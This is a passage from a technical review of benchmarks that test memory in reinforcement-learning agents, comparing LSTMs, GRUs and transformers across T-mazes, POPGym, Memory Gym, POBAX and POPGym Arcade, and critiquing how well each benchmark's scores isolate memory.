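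One could learn more by counting how often trained agents move left first. Agents that do this but then choose the wrong arm have failed to remember or use the cue. If agents never move left first, the problem is credit assignment or exploration, and forcing that move for part of training would help show which.

### A colour and a key

Ni and colleagues repeated the comparison on two tasks with images, using a different learning algorithm. In Passive Visual Match, the agent has to remember a colour while it collects apples and then choose one of three squares, so guessing succeeds a third of the time. In Key-to-Door, the agent can pick up a key in the first phase, then collects apples, and at the end earns a reward at a door only if it took the key. It hardly needs to remember the key, because going to the door is the best final move either way.

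| Task | Long-term memory | Long-term credit assignment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-Maze | Needed | Not needed | Transformer succeeds up to 1,500 steps, LSTM falters at 250 |
| Passive Visual Match | Needed | Not needed | Both end up close to guessing at long delays |
| Key-to-Door | Hardly needed | Needed | Both have low success at 250 steps |
| Active T-Maze | Needed | Needed | Both fail at 250 steps |

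Key-to-Door is better evidence about credit assignment than the active maze. Both networks struggled at the same length as before, but this time memory cannot explain the difficulty. The apples, however, make the early choice harder to evaluate, because the number an agent collects varies for reasons unrelated to the key.

Visual Match is a problem for any simple claim that transformers have solved long-term memory. Beyond 120 steps, the transformer agents chose the right colour only slightly more often than the LSTM agents, and both were close to one third. Yet the same type of network had used a two-way cue after 1,500 steps in the T-maze. Ni and colleagues blame the small share of the final bonus in the total reward of a long episode. The transformers did collect many more apples than the LSTMs, so they had learned something, but not what the task was meant to test. (The LSTM results at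 1,000 steps may also be too favourable, because about 30% of the runs broke down numerically and are missing from the plots.)

A later experiment suggests that the network can do the task but does not reliably learn it. *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (2025) uses a 780-step version in which each apple is worth 1 and the correct colour 100. In one of three training runs, a transformer that could read the whole episode learned to choose correctly every time. In the other two it did not, so an average success rate would not describe any of the runs well.

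*Stable Hadamard Memory* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) introduces a memory that can erase what an agent no longer needs. In one example, which resembles Visual Match, an agent sees a colour code and then picks apples. It should erase what it stored about the apples so that this doesn't interfere with recalling the colour. The network stores a grid of numbers. At each step it multiplies every number by a factor between 0 and 2 that depends on the current input, then adds new information. The product of these factors is designed to stay close to 1 on average, which keeps old information and its gradients from steadily fading or exploding. The paper reports that this agent significantly outperformed earlier memory designs on several benchmarks, including tests of long-term credit assignment.

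This suggests that the choice of memory can affect credit assignment after all. However, Le and colleagues trained their agents with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and can credit an early action with a late reward without passing values back one step at a time. The limits that Ni and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to the learning algorithms they used.

### Does a 1,500-step window count as long-term memory?

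Under the context-based scheme of Cherepanov and colleagues, the 1,500-step result counts as short-term memory because the cue was still part of the agent's input when it reached the junction. The agent never had to decide what to keep, and with a window one step shorter, the cue would have been gone. The transformer's GPU memory use also grows with the square of the window's length, while the LSTM's grows only linearly. An agent that has to run indefinitely cannot keep everything it has seen in such a window.

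On the other hand, the agent did base a decision on something it had last seen about 1,500 steps earlier, as the task requires. The scheme can give different labels to two agents that behave identically. It also produces odd comparisons. *Decision Titan* (2026) reports a T-maze in which the cue matters six steps later and the agents can read only five steps. A standard Decision Transformer, which learns from recorded episodes, failed, while a version with a memory that keeps learning during use passed. The context-based rule classifies remembering for six steps in this maze as long-term memory, but remembering for 1,500 steps in the other maze as short-term memory.

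Finding a cue in a long window is not trivial either, because the transformer has to learn where to look. If it spread its attention evenly over 1,500 steps, the cue would receive less than a thousandth of it. In Visual Match, the colour was also inside the window, but the transformers mostly failed to use it.

The result suggests that a transformer can learn to retrieve one cue from a long record, but it does not show that the agent can retain anything once the record is full. Readers need both the delay and the context length to tell which of these abilities an experiment tested.

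The experiment is narrow in other ways. The best transformer in the passive maze had a single layer, so the result is weak evidence about large networks. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs also depends on the task. On most of the simulated robot tasks that need only a short memory, the LSTM agents learned from less experience. And the cue is one bit that never changes, whereas in the later Endless T-Maze new cues replace old ones.

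### Longer corridors and misleading cues

*ELMUR* (Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) tested retention well beyond the context window. Its transformer, also called ELMUR, reads ten-step segments and carries a fixed number of memory slots from each segment to the next. After training on three segments at a time, it always chose correctly in corridors of up to a million steps, which clearly counts as long-term memory under the context-based rule. But the network learned by imitating correct behaviour, so it didn't have to explore or trace a reward back to earlier actions. The test therefore shows that the network can hold a cue over a million steps, but not that an agent could learn by trial and error that the cue is worth holding.

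*Memo* (2025) shows how hard that discovery can be. It uses reinforcement learning in a 10,000-step T-maze where the agent can only move forward until it chooses a room. One of the agents repeatedly summarises its past and passes the summary on, so gradients have to travel back through every summary. This agent reached a perfect average reward at some points in training but never kept it for three successive checkpoints. The network could evidently carry the cue for 10,000 steps, but it lacked a stable way to learn to do so.

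*MATE* (2026) makes the active maze harder by showing the agent a false cue at the starting point and adding a barrier that stops it from moving towards the junction at the first step. The barrier removes the head start an agent could gain by ignoring the true cue. But the false cue adds a way to fail, because an agent may visit the true cue, remember both, and trust the wrong one. A low score in this maze could mean that the agent did not look, did not remember, or did not learn which cue to believe.

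The original passive maze is still used as a quick check. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) includes one with a 128-cell corridor among its four tests. In another, CountRecall, the agent is dealt 104 cards from four categories and must report at every step how many cards of a given category have appeared so far. The corridor only requires the agent to hold one bit unchanged, whereas answering every question in CountRecall requires it to keep four running totals and update one with each new card.

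## Tests of how much is remembered, in what order, and what is replaced

An agent in a T-maze has to remember one bit, and nothing it sees later changes that bit. A warehouse robot has to remember where many boxes are and perhaps which arrived first, and when someone moves a box, it has to replace the old location with the new one. An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, an agent that never forgets a cue may still be unable to hold twenty of them or to discard one that is out of date.

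### Capacity and order in POPGym

*POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023) compares 13 networks on 15 small partially observable tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The observations are short lists of numbers, so vision hardly matters. In Repeat First, the agent has to remember only the first value, which is one of four and so takes two bits of memory however long the episode lasts. In Repeat Previous, the agent has to name the value it saw k steps ago, so it must remember the last k values in order, which takes 2k bits. At every step it must add the new value and drop the oldest.

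In Autoencode, the agent must recall every card in a shuffled deck. Morad and colleagues write that the agent names the cards in order, but Cherepanov and colleagues calculated a wide range of delays between seeing a card and naming it. That range fits reverse order, in which the agent names the last card first. In the original order, the delay would be the same for every card.

Morad and colleagues trained all the networks with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, and limited each network's internal state to 256 numbers. Scores run from −1 to 1. The GRU had the highest average score across all tasks, 0.349. The IndRNN, a recurrent network in which each unit feeds back only to itself, was second with 0.259, and the LSTM was third with 0.255. A memoryless network averaged 0.067.

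The ranking of the networks varies by task. The table shows results for five tasks, at a difficulty where the networks differ, with the best score among all 13 networks in bold. The LMU keeps a compressed record of a recent window, here 64 steps, and the TCN reads only the last four. In Count Recall, the agent keeps a running count of each value it has seen. Concentration is the card game of finding matching pairs.

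| Network | Repeat First, hard | Repeat Previous, medium | Count Recall, easy | Autoencode, easy | Concentration, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.94 | −0.32 | 0.18 | **−0.28** | −0.04 |
| LSTM | 0.28 | −0.28 | **0.51** | −0.31 | −0.08 |
| IndRNN | **0.97** | −0.30 | −0.04 | −0.33 | 0.14 |
| LMU | −0.41 | **0.79** | −0.21 | −0.37 | −0.06 |
| TCN | −0.46 | −0.48 | −0.39 | −0.41 | **0.25** |
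| No memory | −0.36 | −0.49 | −0.85 | −0.47 | −0.05 |

A different model does best on each of the five tasks. The LMU's results probably reflect its design, since a record of the recent past helps with recalling what happened k steps ago, but not with recalling a first step that grows ever more distant. The TCN sees only four steps, so it can't recall cards from much earlier in the game, and its win at Concentration casts doubt on that task as a test of long-term memory.

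The best Autoencode score is still poor. Guessing among four answers would earn −0.5 if right and wrong answers counted equally. On that assumption, the GRU named about 36% of the cards correctly and the memoryless network about 26%. With the largest deck, the best network named 28% correctly. Morad and colleagues suspect that PPO, rather than the memory models, kept the scores low, because all 13 networks ended up with nearly the same reward. The scores therefore don't establish that a GRU cannot remember a deck of cards.

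### Scores that a clock can explain

POPGym includes a memoryless network that sees the number of the current step, which serves as a control. At the medium level of Count Recall, this network scored −0.519, slightly better than any network with memory, while the memoryless network without the step number scored −0.907. The counts rise during the episode, so a network can guess reasonably well from the step number alone. Without this control, the whole advantage of the networks with memory over the plain memoryless network would have seemed to come from memory.

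The network with the clock also had the best score in the easy version of Battleship, where the agent fires at ships on a board it cannot see and is penalized for firing at the same square twice. An agent that knows the step number can follow a fixed schedule that targets a different square each time.

Even the plain memoryless network averaged 0.489 in the easy version of Repeat First, far above guessing, though its results varied widely between runs. It may have done this by copying its previous action, which is included in its observations. In the mazes, it beat every network with memory on almost every task. Morad and colleagues attribute this to wall-following, which lets an agent cover a simple maze without remembering where it has been. They add that random actions can get the agent out of loops where it would otherwise be stuck.

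### Order and number in the Long-term Memory Benchmark

Imitation learning needs no rewards, so it rules out difficulty learning from rewards, which might explain failures like those in Autoencode. *Learning Memory Mechanisms for Decision Making through Demonstrations* (Yue, Liu and Stone, 2024) uses imitation learning on its Long-term Memory Benchmark, a set of three grid-world tasks. Two of them, Ordering and Counting, require the agent to remember the order and number of things it saw earlier.

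A transformer that could read the whole episode succeeded 59.4% of the time at Ordering and 6% at Counting. The Ordering figure is an average across runs, some nearly perfect and others close to zero, as with the transformers in Visual Match.

To find out what was missing, Yue and colleagues added pairs (p, q) to the demonstrations, each meaning that the decision at step q depends on the observation at step p. If the agent saw an object at step 12 and needed it at step 80, the pair was (12, 80). An extra term in the training loss trained one of the transformer's attention heads to attend from step 80 to step 12. Success at Ordering rose to 99.9% with the same memory size, so the obstacle had been learning which past steps mattered.

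The counting score rose only to 6.5%, so attending to the right places was not enough, possibly because attention returns a weighted average, and the average of three identical objects is the same as the average of six. Yue and colleagues make a related point about another task where the method failed, which is that a head that must attend to everything does not, in effect, single anything out. The same network can thus fail tests of order and number for different reasons.

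### Lists that grow

Autoencode and Ordering have a fixed size, so an agent that reaches the top score might be able to remember more than they require. *Memory Gym* (Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues, 2023) removes this limit with endless versions of three tasks, modelled on the party game in which each player repeats a list of packed items and adds one.

In the finite version of Mortar Mayhem, the agent stands still while ten commands appear, each telling it to move to a neighbouring tile or stay put. It then has to carry them out in order, and one mistake ends the episode. In the endless version, each round shows the agent one new command without repeating the earlier ones, and the agent has to carry out all the commands so far in order. This continues until it makes a mistake.

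In Mystery Path, the agent follows an invisible path and returns to the start whenever it steps off, so it has to remember the safe tiles and its errors. In the endless version, the path keeps extending to the right. An episode ends if the agent falls twice at the same place, falls before its furthest point so far, or takes more than 20 steps to reach the next tile. In Searing Spotlights, the agent collects coins in a dark arena while avoiding moving lights, and it usually has to work out its position from its past actions. In the endless version, whenever the agent collects a coin, a new one appears and stays visible for only six frames.

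Pleines and colleagues compared a GRU with Transformer-XL, a transformer that can attend to stored states from a sliding window of past steps. The figures for the endless tasks are averages of the middle half of the results.

| Task | Finite version | Endless version |
|---|---|---|
| Mortar Mayhem | Transformer-XL completes all 10 commands, GRU about 6 | GRU carries out 125 commands, Transformer-XL 18 |
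| Mystery Path | Both succeed, Transformer-XL with half the training | GRU returns 2.65, Transformer-XL 2.02 |
| Searing Spotlights | GRU learns with less training | GRU collects about 20 coins, Transformer-XL 6 |

The transformer leads in two of the finite tasks and in none of the endless ones. In Mortar Mayhem, however, a sevenfold difference in score corresponds to only a roughly threefold difference in how much each agent remembered. An agent that completes n rounds has carried out 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 commands. Fifteen rounds make 120 commands and five rounds make 15, so the GRU's list was about 15 commands long when it failed, and the transformer's about five. The figure of 125 cannot be the length of the list, because the agent would then have carried out 7,875 commands in a typical episode of 3,462 steps.

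Fifteen is also more than the ten commands in the finite task, where the GRU completed only six, so its low score there did not reflect the network's capacity. The endless task is probably easier to learn because it starts with one command and lengthens the list only when the agent succeeds. Each round also makes the agent repeat the old commands, so it can use its recent moves as reminders. The endless task is therefore a less strict test of remembering a list without rehearsal.

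Limited capacity does not easily explain the transformer's low score either. Pleines and colleagues tried larger networks, as well as windows of 384 and 512 steps, which are long enough to hold its typical episode of 288 steps. Neither change closed the gap with the GRU. When they trained the transformer to predict the tile it should move to next, using answers that an agent would not normally have, it carried out as many as 50 commands, which corresponds to a list of about nine. Like the transformer in the Ordering task, it improved when training gave it better guidance about what to represent. It still fell well short of the GRU, and they did not find the full explanation.

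One of their controls in Mortar Mayhem separates remembering the commands from keeping one's place in the list. They showed agents the complete list at every step, so the agents didn't have to memorise it. An agent without memory still failed because it could not tell how far down the list it was, but with a clock it completed 9.5 of the 10 commands. A low score on the full task could therefore come from forgetting the commands or losing one's place.

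### Replacing an outdated cue

Old commands remain valid in all the Memory Gym lists, but Shchendrigin and colleagues built tasks in which old information becomes wrong. Their Endless T-Maze is a chain of corridors, each ending in a junction. At the first step of each corridor, the agent sees a cue for left or right. After that, it sees only its position in the corridor. Each new cue replaces the old one, so the agent never needs to store more than one bit, however many corridors there are. A correct turn earns 1 point and a wrong turn loses 1, while a penalty of 0.01 discourages wasted steps.

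An LSTM can do this with a single number c, which it updates at each step by

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ,

where g is the new content and f and i are gates between 0 and 1. Let c be −1 for left and +1 for right. While the agent walks, f stays at 1 and i at 0, so c does not change. When a new cue appears, f drops to 0 and i rises to 1, which erases the old cue and stores the new one. A network that can only add would fail here. A running sum is exactly what the Tiger problem requires, but after a left cue and a right cue it comes to 0, and the agent doesn't know which way to turn.

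Corridors have either a fixed length or a random length up to a maximum. With a fixed length, the cue always appears the same number of steps before the junction, so an agent can learn to look back that far. With random lengths, it has to find the latest cue however long ago it appeared. The table gives success rates for corridors with a fixed or maximum length of 10. The gated transformer is the Gated Transformer-XL. Stable Hadamard Memory is the design by Le and colleagues, and Fast and Forgetful Memory keeps traces of the past that fade at set rates.

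| Corridor length | Corridors | LSTM | Gated transformer | Stable Hadamard Memory | Fast and Forgetful Memory | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Fixed | 3 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Fixed | 5 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Fixed | 10 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Random | 1 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
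| Random | 3 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 5 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 10 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When corridor lengths are random, the LSTM is the only agent that reliably replaces old cues. Fast and Forgetful Memory can store a cue through one corridor of random length and can replace cues when lengths are fixed, but it fails when it has to replace cues across corridors of random length. Shchendrigin and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a forgetting mechanism it can learn to control. They also compared the LSTM with a GRU and with a recurrent network that has no gates. The ungated network handled only some changes in the number of corridors, the GRU handled these and some changes in length, and the LSTM did best on new lengths. This comparison supports their explanation better than the main table does, because these three networks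 are more alike than the agents in the table.

One problem with the main table as evidence about memory is that some agents did worse than guessing. An agent that walks properly and guesses at each junction would get through three corridors 12.5% of the time, but Fast and Forgetful Memory never got through three random corridors. The memoryless agent succeeded only 24% of the time in a single random corridor, where guessing gives 50%. Forgetting the cue cannot explain scores below chance, so these agents must have failed at something else, such as turning at the right moment.

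The LSTM agent's lead may partly reflect more frequent updates and more exploration during training. Every agent had two million steps of experience, but according to the settings Shchendrigin and colleagues list, the LSTM agent updated its policy after every 2,048 steps, which allows nearly 1,000 rounds of updates. The two structured memories and the memoryless agent collected 65,536 steps per round, which allows about 30. The LSTM agent also received a bonus for varied actions that was 100 times as large.

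The results are also less certain than they look. The paper reports ten training runs per result, but the LSTM's success rate of 0.69 has a standard error of 0.31, which is too large for ten success rates between 0 and 1. Three runs could produce it, if two were perfect and the third succeeded 7% of the time. The gated transformer also did better with ten fixed corridors of length 5 than with five (61% against 4%), whereas a limit on how often it could replace a cue would make it do worse with more corridors.

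### Keeping a map up to date

Color-Cubes requires an agent to replace some of what it knows and keep the rest. At the start, the agent sees the position and colour of every cube on a grid and learns which colour to look for. The colours then disappear. At each step, one of the other cubes may jump to a new position, which triggers an update. When the agent reaches the target cube and interacts with it, the agent earns a point, that cube also jumps, and the agent gets a new target.

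The Trivial level has one cube and one target, so nothing needs replacing. The Medium level has three cubes and three targets in turn, and each update gives all positions and colours. At the Extreme level, an update after a jump gives only positions. Suppose red was at (1, 1), blue at (3, 4) and green at (5, 2), and the agent now sees cubes at (1, 1), (2, 5) and (5, 2). It has to infer that blue has moved to (2, 5), which it can do only if it remembers the old map.

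The agents' ranking changed again at the Trivial level. The gated transformer and both structured memories succeeded every time, while the LSTM succeeded 52% of the time. Every agent scored zero at the Medium and Extreme levels.

Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that the memories fail when a task requires more than forgetting. The zeros at the Medium level are weak evidence for this. A cube jumps with a probability of 0.3 at each step, so the agent sees the complete map again after about three steps on average. Two random cells on the five-by-five grid are also only about three steps apart. The task therefore needs little long-term memory, yet even agents that could hold a cue for ten steps in a T-maze scored zero. They may not have learned to reach three targets in a row. A version that always displays the colours would test whether they can do this without memory.

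### What a single memory score can mean

An average over several memory tasks depends on how many tasks of each kind the designer includes. Across the hard version of Repeat First and the medium version of Repeat Previous, the GRU averages 0.31 and the LMU 0.19. Adding a second task just like Repeat Previous would reverse their order, with the LMU averaging 0.39 and the GRU 0.10. The GRU's first place in POPGym means it suits POPGym's mixture of tasks, under that training method, better than the other 12 networks.

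Some changes in ranking reflect differences in the memories themselves. For example, an LMU with a 64-step window does better on recent values than on distant ones, as expected. Other changes come from training. In the finite Mortar Mayhem, training Transformer-XL to also reconstruct the image on the screen raised its score from about one command to all ten. The same addition lowered its score from 18 to 10 in the endless version, and slightly lowered the GRU's score in the finite version. Without the reconstruction task, the GRU would have ranked above Transformer-XL in the finite version. These benchmarks rank whole agents, each with its own training method, but separate scores for each ability at least let researchers see where the training method might be responsible.

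### Are these tasks too artificial?

Reciting a shuffled deck backwards is not useful in itself, and skill at it may not carry over to richer environments. Bhethanabhotla and colleagues provide some evidence for this objection by comparing a GRU with recurrent networks whose internal states are complex numbers, on tasks from Tao and colleagues' POBAX benchmark. In a T-maze with a 75-step corridor, the GRU and the new networks ended with similar scores. In RockSample, where a rover has to judge the quality of many rocks with an unreliable sensor, the best new network earned about twice as much reward as the GRU.

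The usual reply is that a diagnostic test should vary only one thing, so that a failure has few possible causes. The RockSample result shows why this matters, since the new networks may hold more information, average out noise better or learn faster, and the score does not distinguish between these. Bhethanabhotla and colleagues also tuned the training settings of their own networks but kept the benchmark's existing settings for the GRU. RockSample can show that one agent is more useful than another, but a simpler task is needed to find out why.

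This defence applies only to tasks that vary one thing, and several of the tasks above vary more than one. A larger deck in Autoencode increases both the amount to remember and the delay. The Endless T-Maze comes closer, since adding corridors increases the number of replacements while the agent still stores one bit. But more corridors also mean more chances to fail. An agent that handles each corridor correctly 95% of the time gets through ten of them only 60% of the time. The success rate per corridor would be a better measure of whether replacing a cue becomes harder with repetition.

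Diagnostic tasks can be very different from their intended use. Yue (2025), in *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale*, wants household robots to remember where clothes belong and how to get from room to room over days or weeks, but tests the proposed memory method in small simulated worlds with a few simple rules. Researchers could measure how much this difference matters by training the same agents on both diagnostic tasks and tasks closer to the intended use. The diagnostic scores would have some predictive value if the agents that hold the longest lists in Mortar Mayhem also gained most in tasks that require remembering many objects, but not in those that require remembering only one.

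## Comparing agents that see more with agents that see less

If the agents that scored zero on the harder levels of Color-Cubes also scored zero with the colours always in view, memory would not be the main obstacle. If they did well, the difference between the two scores would show how much they could gain by remembering.

Tao and colleagues turn this comparison into a requirement for benchmarks. They keep the task and the learning method the same and vary how much of the state the agent sees. A task is *memory-improvable* if agents that see more score higher than otherwise equal agents that see less. The score of a memoryless agent with little information is the floor, and the score of an agent with more information is the ceiling. A good memory should raise an agent's score from the floor towards the ceiling. If the two scores are the same, either the missing information hardly matters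 or something else limits the agents' scores.

### Three views of Battleship

In the POBAX version of Battleship, an agent fires at squares on a 10-by-10 grid until it has hit every part of four hidden ships, which cover 14 squares. Each shot costs 1 point, and hitting the last part earns 100. The agent could have any of three views:

- *Last shot only*: the square it last fired at and whether it hit.
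- *All past shots*: a grid that shows every hit and miss so far.
- *Ships visible*: the same grid with the ships drawn in.

Comparing an agent that sees only its last shot with one that sees all its shots measures how much memory could help, because the grid of all shots contains only what the agent could have remembered for itself. Comparing an agent that sees all its shots with one that sees the ships measures the benefit of information that memory could not supply, because past shots don't show where undiscovered ships are.

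A perfect player that can see the ships needs 14 shots and scores about 86. Suppose the best possible player averages 50 when it sees the grid of past shots and 20 when it sees only the last shot. A recurrent agent that sees only its last shot and scores 45 has then gained 25 of the 30 points that memory could add, or 83%. If its score were compared with that of the player who sees the ships, it would seem to have closed only 38% of the gap.

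Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, make the same distinction for control problems. An agent's shortfall from the best full-state policy is its shortfall from the best policy that uses only the history, plus an "information penalty" that no learner can avoid. Of the 41-point shortfall in the Battleship example, the agent could still gain 5 points, and the other 36 are the penalty. To know the best achievable score in advance, they choose a policy first and then construct a task for which it is optimal.

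Tao and colleagues use the right reference for Battleship. Their ceiling is the average score of a computed policy that uses all past shots to estimate where the ships are. However, the environment helps the memoryless agent by blocking any shot at a square it has already tried. Without this rule, the agent would need memory just to avoid repeating shots. With it, memory helps only in using the pattern of hits and misses to choose the next square.

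The earlier POPGym results seemed to show that memory does not help in games such as Battleship. Tao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to training settings that other researchers had left at their defaults. POPGym's Battleship rules may also contribute to the disagreement, since they allow repeated shots.

### Floors and ceilings in POBAX

POBAX (Partially Observable Benchmarks in JAX) has eleven tasks. JAX is a software library that lets thousands of copies of an environment run on one graphics processor. The last column of the table follows from each task's rules.

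| Task | What the floor agent sees | What the ceiling agent has | Could memory supply the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze with a corridor of length 10 | The cue at the first step | The cue at every step | Yes |
| RockSample with 11 or 15 rocks | Its position and its latest check of a rock | The latest result for every rock | Yes |
| Battleship | The last shot and its result | A computed policy that uses all past shots | Yes |
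| Walker and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots | Velocities | Velocities and positions | Largely, by adding up velocities |
| Two grid mazes | The six cells in front of it | The whole map, including the goal | Only in part |
| Ant and HalfCheetah from images | One image | The simulator's own measurements | Largely |
| Crafter, a survival game | The screen without the inventory | The regular game, including the inventory | Largely |

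Tao and colleagues tested three memory algorithms based on PPO. One uses a GRU, another uses Transformer-XL, and the third adds a training term called the λ-discrepancy, which penalises disagreement between two estimates of future reward that should agree if the agent's internal state contains everything relevant. For each algorithm and task, they tuned the learning rate and related settings over a few training runs, then trained 30 new agents with the best settings. All three algorithms scored above the floor and below the ceiling across the suite. With 30 runs, one or two lucky agents are unlikely to explain the gaps, which is a real concern with only three runs.

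The ceiling set by an agent that sees more is sometimes higher than memory alone can reach. In the mazes, the starting point and the goal change with every episode. The ceiling agent sees the goal on its map from the first step, whereas an agent with perfect memory still has to find it, so the gap between them includes the time spent searching. Similarly, a Battleship agent that could see the ships would have an advantage that no amount of memory could match.

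In RockSample, the extra information given to the ceiling agent leaves out something that memory could supply. The sensor is right 75% of the time at the greatest distance, and the ceiling agent sees only the latest result for each rock. An agent that remembered three independent readings and took the majority would be right 84% of the time. (The ceiling agent also has a recurrent network, so it could learn to combine readings itself.)

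In Crafter, the ceiling score comes from a transformer trained on the regular game. According to the appendix, the transformer takes a list of 8,268 numbers as input rather than an image. The floor and ceiling agents therefore differ in both network and input format, and either difference could change the score even if the inventory did not matter.

Tao and colleagues built a third, larger maze but left it out because finding the goal was too hard for all three algorithms. As in DMLab, poor exploration can hide the benefit of better memory. Even in the two smaller mazes, agents needed 256 and 512 parallel copies of the environment to learn effectively.

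### Gaps with other causes

A popular group of control tasks hides either the positions or the velocities of a simulated robot. Tao and colleagues found that, more often than not, a recurrent agent that saw only one of these outperformed a memoryless agent that saw both, for example in the position-only versions of Ant and Walker. Memory cannot explain this result, because an agent that sees the full state has nothing useful to remember. The recurrent network must have helped in some other way, as it seems to have done on Atari games that hardly need memory.

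They kept only the velocity-only versions of Walker and HalfCheetah, where they did find a gap, and used a recurrent network for the ceiling because it performed better. This makes the ceiling a better estimate of what a recurrent agent can achieve. But the ceiling agent has both the full state and recurrence, and the floor agent has neither, so some of the gap may come from recurrence alone. The same applies to RockSample.

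General training settings also change the scores. In the velocity-only Walker, wider networks did better, but the gains shrank as the width rose from 32 to 256 units. In the smaller maze, agents generally did better with 256 parallel environments than with 64, given the same total experience. With the default of 128 steps per environment between updates, ten million steps allow about 1,200 rounds of updates with 64 environments and about 300 steadier rounds with 256.

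Researchers who compare a new memory network with a published score may therefore be measuring a difference in width or batch size. To prevent this, Tao and colleagues recommend fixed general settings for each task. They claim memory improvability only under those settings, so it is a property of the task and training method together rather than of the task alone. Their agents still differ slightly in their inputs, because those with memory receive their last action, while the floor agents receive it only in Battleship. The last action can itself carry information from the past, as it does in Repeat First.

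Even when two agents have identical networks and settings, the performance gap between the one with full information and the one with partial information can overstate how much memory would help. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) analyses a control problem simple enough to solve exactly, in which the agent tries to keep a visible quantity near zero while a hidden one disturbs it. The best controller that uses the whole history has an average cost of 0.199. The best memoryless controller of the kind the agent can learn has a cost of 0.220, about 10% higher. But the learning rule converges to a policy with a cost of about 0.30, which is 35% higher than that of the best memoryless controller. Lack of memory therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the learned policy's excess cost over the best history-based controller.

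The rest comes from a bias in learning. The agent estimates the future cost of each situation from the visible quantity alone. The hidden quantity keeps pushing the visible one away from zero, and the agent wrongly attributes this to the visible quantity itself. At the best memoryless policy, its estimate of how sharply costs curve upwards is 16.7 instead of 1.11, so it learns to correct far too strongly. An agent whose value estimates used the full state would not have this bias. Comparing the two agents would suggest a large benefit from memory, when most of the benefit comes from better value estimates.

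In Gözel's experiments with deep networks, memory of past observations did not help, but learning from a longer run of actual rewards before relying on estimates did. The result covers one family of problems, and there is no proof that learning always settles at the predicted point. However, six simulated agents that started at the best memoryless policy all moved away from it in the predicted direction. For a benchmark such as POBAX, a gap between agents that see more and agents that see less is therefore good evidence that missing information lowers the score, but weaker evidence that memory would fix the problem.

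### Paired games in POPGym Arcade

Researchers can separate the effect of hidden information from the other effects of recurrence by training agents with and without memory on both the full and the partial view of a task. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) does this with ten small video games, including Battleship, Minesweeper, Breakout and Tetris. Each game has a full and a partial version, three levels of difficulty and two image sizes, which makes 120 environments. The two versions of a game share the same underlying rules, image format and five actions, so the same network can play either.

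The full version may still hide some information. In Minesweeper, it shows the numbered tiles the player has uncovered but not the mines, so it corresponds to the all-shots view of Battleship. In principle, an agent with a perfect memory could therefore score as well on the partial version as on the full one.

Wang and colleagues define two measures:

- *Observability gap*: the memory agent's score on the full version minus its score on the partial version.
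- *Memory bias*: the memory agent's score on the full version minus a memoryless agent's score on the full version.

The memory bias measures how adding the memory network changes an agent's score when there is nothing to remember, including the effects of extra weights and harder training. A memory agent's score on the partial version equals the memoryless agent's score on the full version, plus the memory bias, minus the observability gap.

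Seven memory networks were compared over all the games. On the partial versions, the GatedDeltaNet and the MinGRU, a simplified GRU, did about equally well, averaging 0.469 and 0.471. But the GatedDeltaNet lost less when information was hidden (its observability gap was 0.090 smaller) and more for reasons unrelated to hidden information (its memory bias was 0.091 worse). Someone who wants the better memory should therefore start from the GatedDeltaNet and try to make it easier to train, which is not apparent from the average scores alone.

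Each of the seven networks had a negative memory bias on average, even though a bypass let the policy ignore the memory. In Battleship and Minesweeper, adding memory layers beyond a certain point tended to make the bias worse, and enlarging the internal state tended to narrow the observability gap. A designer can use the two measures to decide what to change. These trends come from three training runs per setting.

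Neither measure is reliable on its own. The table gives scores for a memoryless agent and for an agent with a linear transformer, which summarises its past in a fixed-size state. In Navigator, the agent looks for treasure and must avoid explosives.

| Game | Agent | Full version | Partial version | Observability gap | Memory bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship, easy | No memory | 0.85 | 0.60 | – | – |
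| | Linear transformer | 0.66 | 0.77 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Navigator, medium | No memory | 0.86 | −0.19 | – | – |
| | Linear transformer | −0.27 | −0.28 | 0.01 | −1.13 |

In Navigator, the linear transformer plays badly in both versions, so hiding information barely lowers its score. Its observability gap of almost zero is therefore not evidence that it remembers everything it needs. The memoryless agent's scores show that the full version is learnable and that hiding information matters a great deal. In Battleship, the linear transformer scores 0.17 higher than the memoryless agent in the partial version but 0.19 lower in the full version. If the training difficulty that lowers its score in the full version also does so in the partial version, comparing the agents on the partial version alone would understate the benefit of its memory.

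People average 0.33 on the partial versions, below both the GatedDeltaNet and the MinGRU, so a human score would be a poor ceiling for these games. Scores on the full version give a more direct ceiling.

### Tracing a decision back to past observations

Wang and colleagues use gradients to measure which past observations an agent uses, which scores do not show. Near the end of a game, they calculate how much a slight change to each pixel of each earlier image would change the agent's value estimates, which are its predictions of future reward for each action. They add up the changes for each image and divide by the total for all images to get that image's share. They then average these shares over many games and call the result the recall density.

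In the full versions, the current image contains everything that affects future rewards, so an ideal agent's value estimates would depend on that image alone. But in every game, images from the first two thirds of play substantially influenced every memory network's estimates. Some of these images showed nothing useful, such as an empty board. Wang and colleagues call this *value smearing* and suggest it may be one reason adding memory lowers scores.

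The habit makes agents fragile. When the researchers added noise to one earlier image, the agent's preferred action could change much later. The network that processes images might have caused this, rather than the memory, so they also shuffled the first few observations of a game without altering the images themselves. This could also change later decisions. A recurrent agent can carry the effect of one odd observation in its internal state for a long time.

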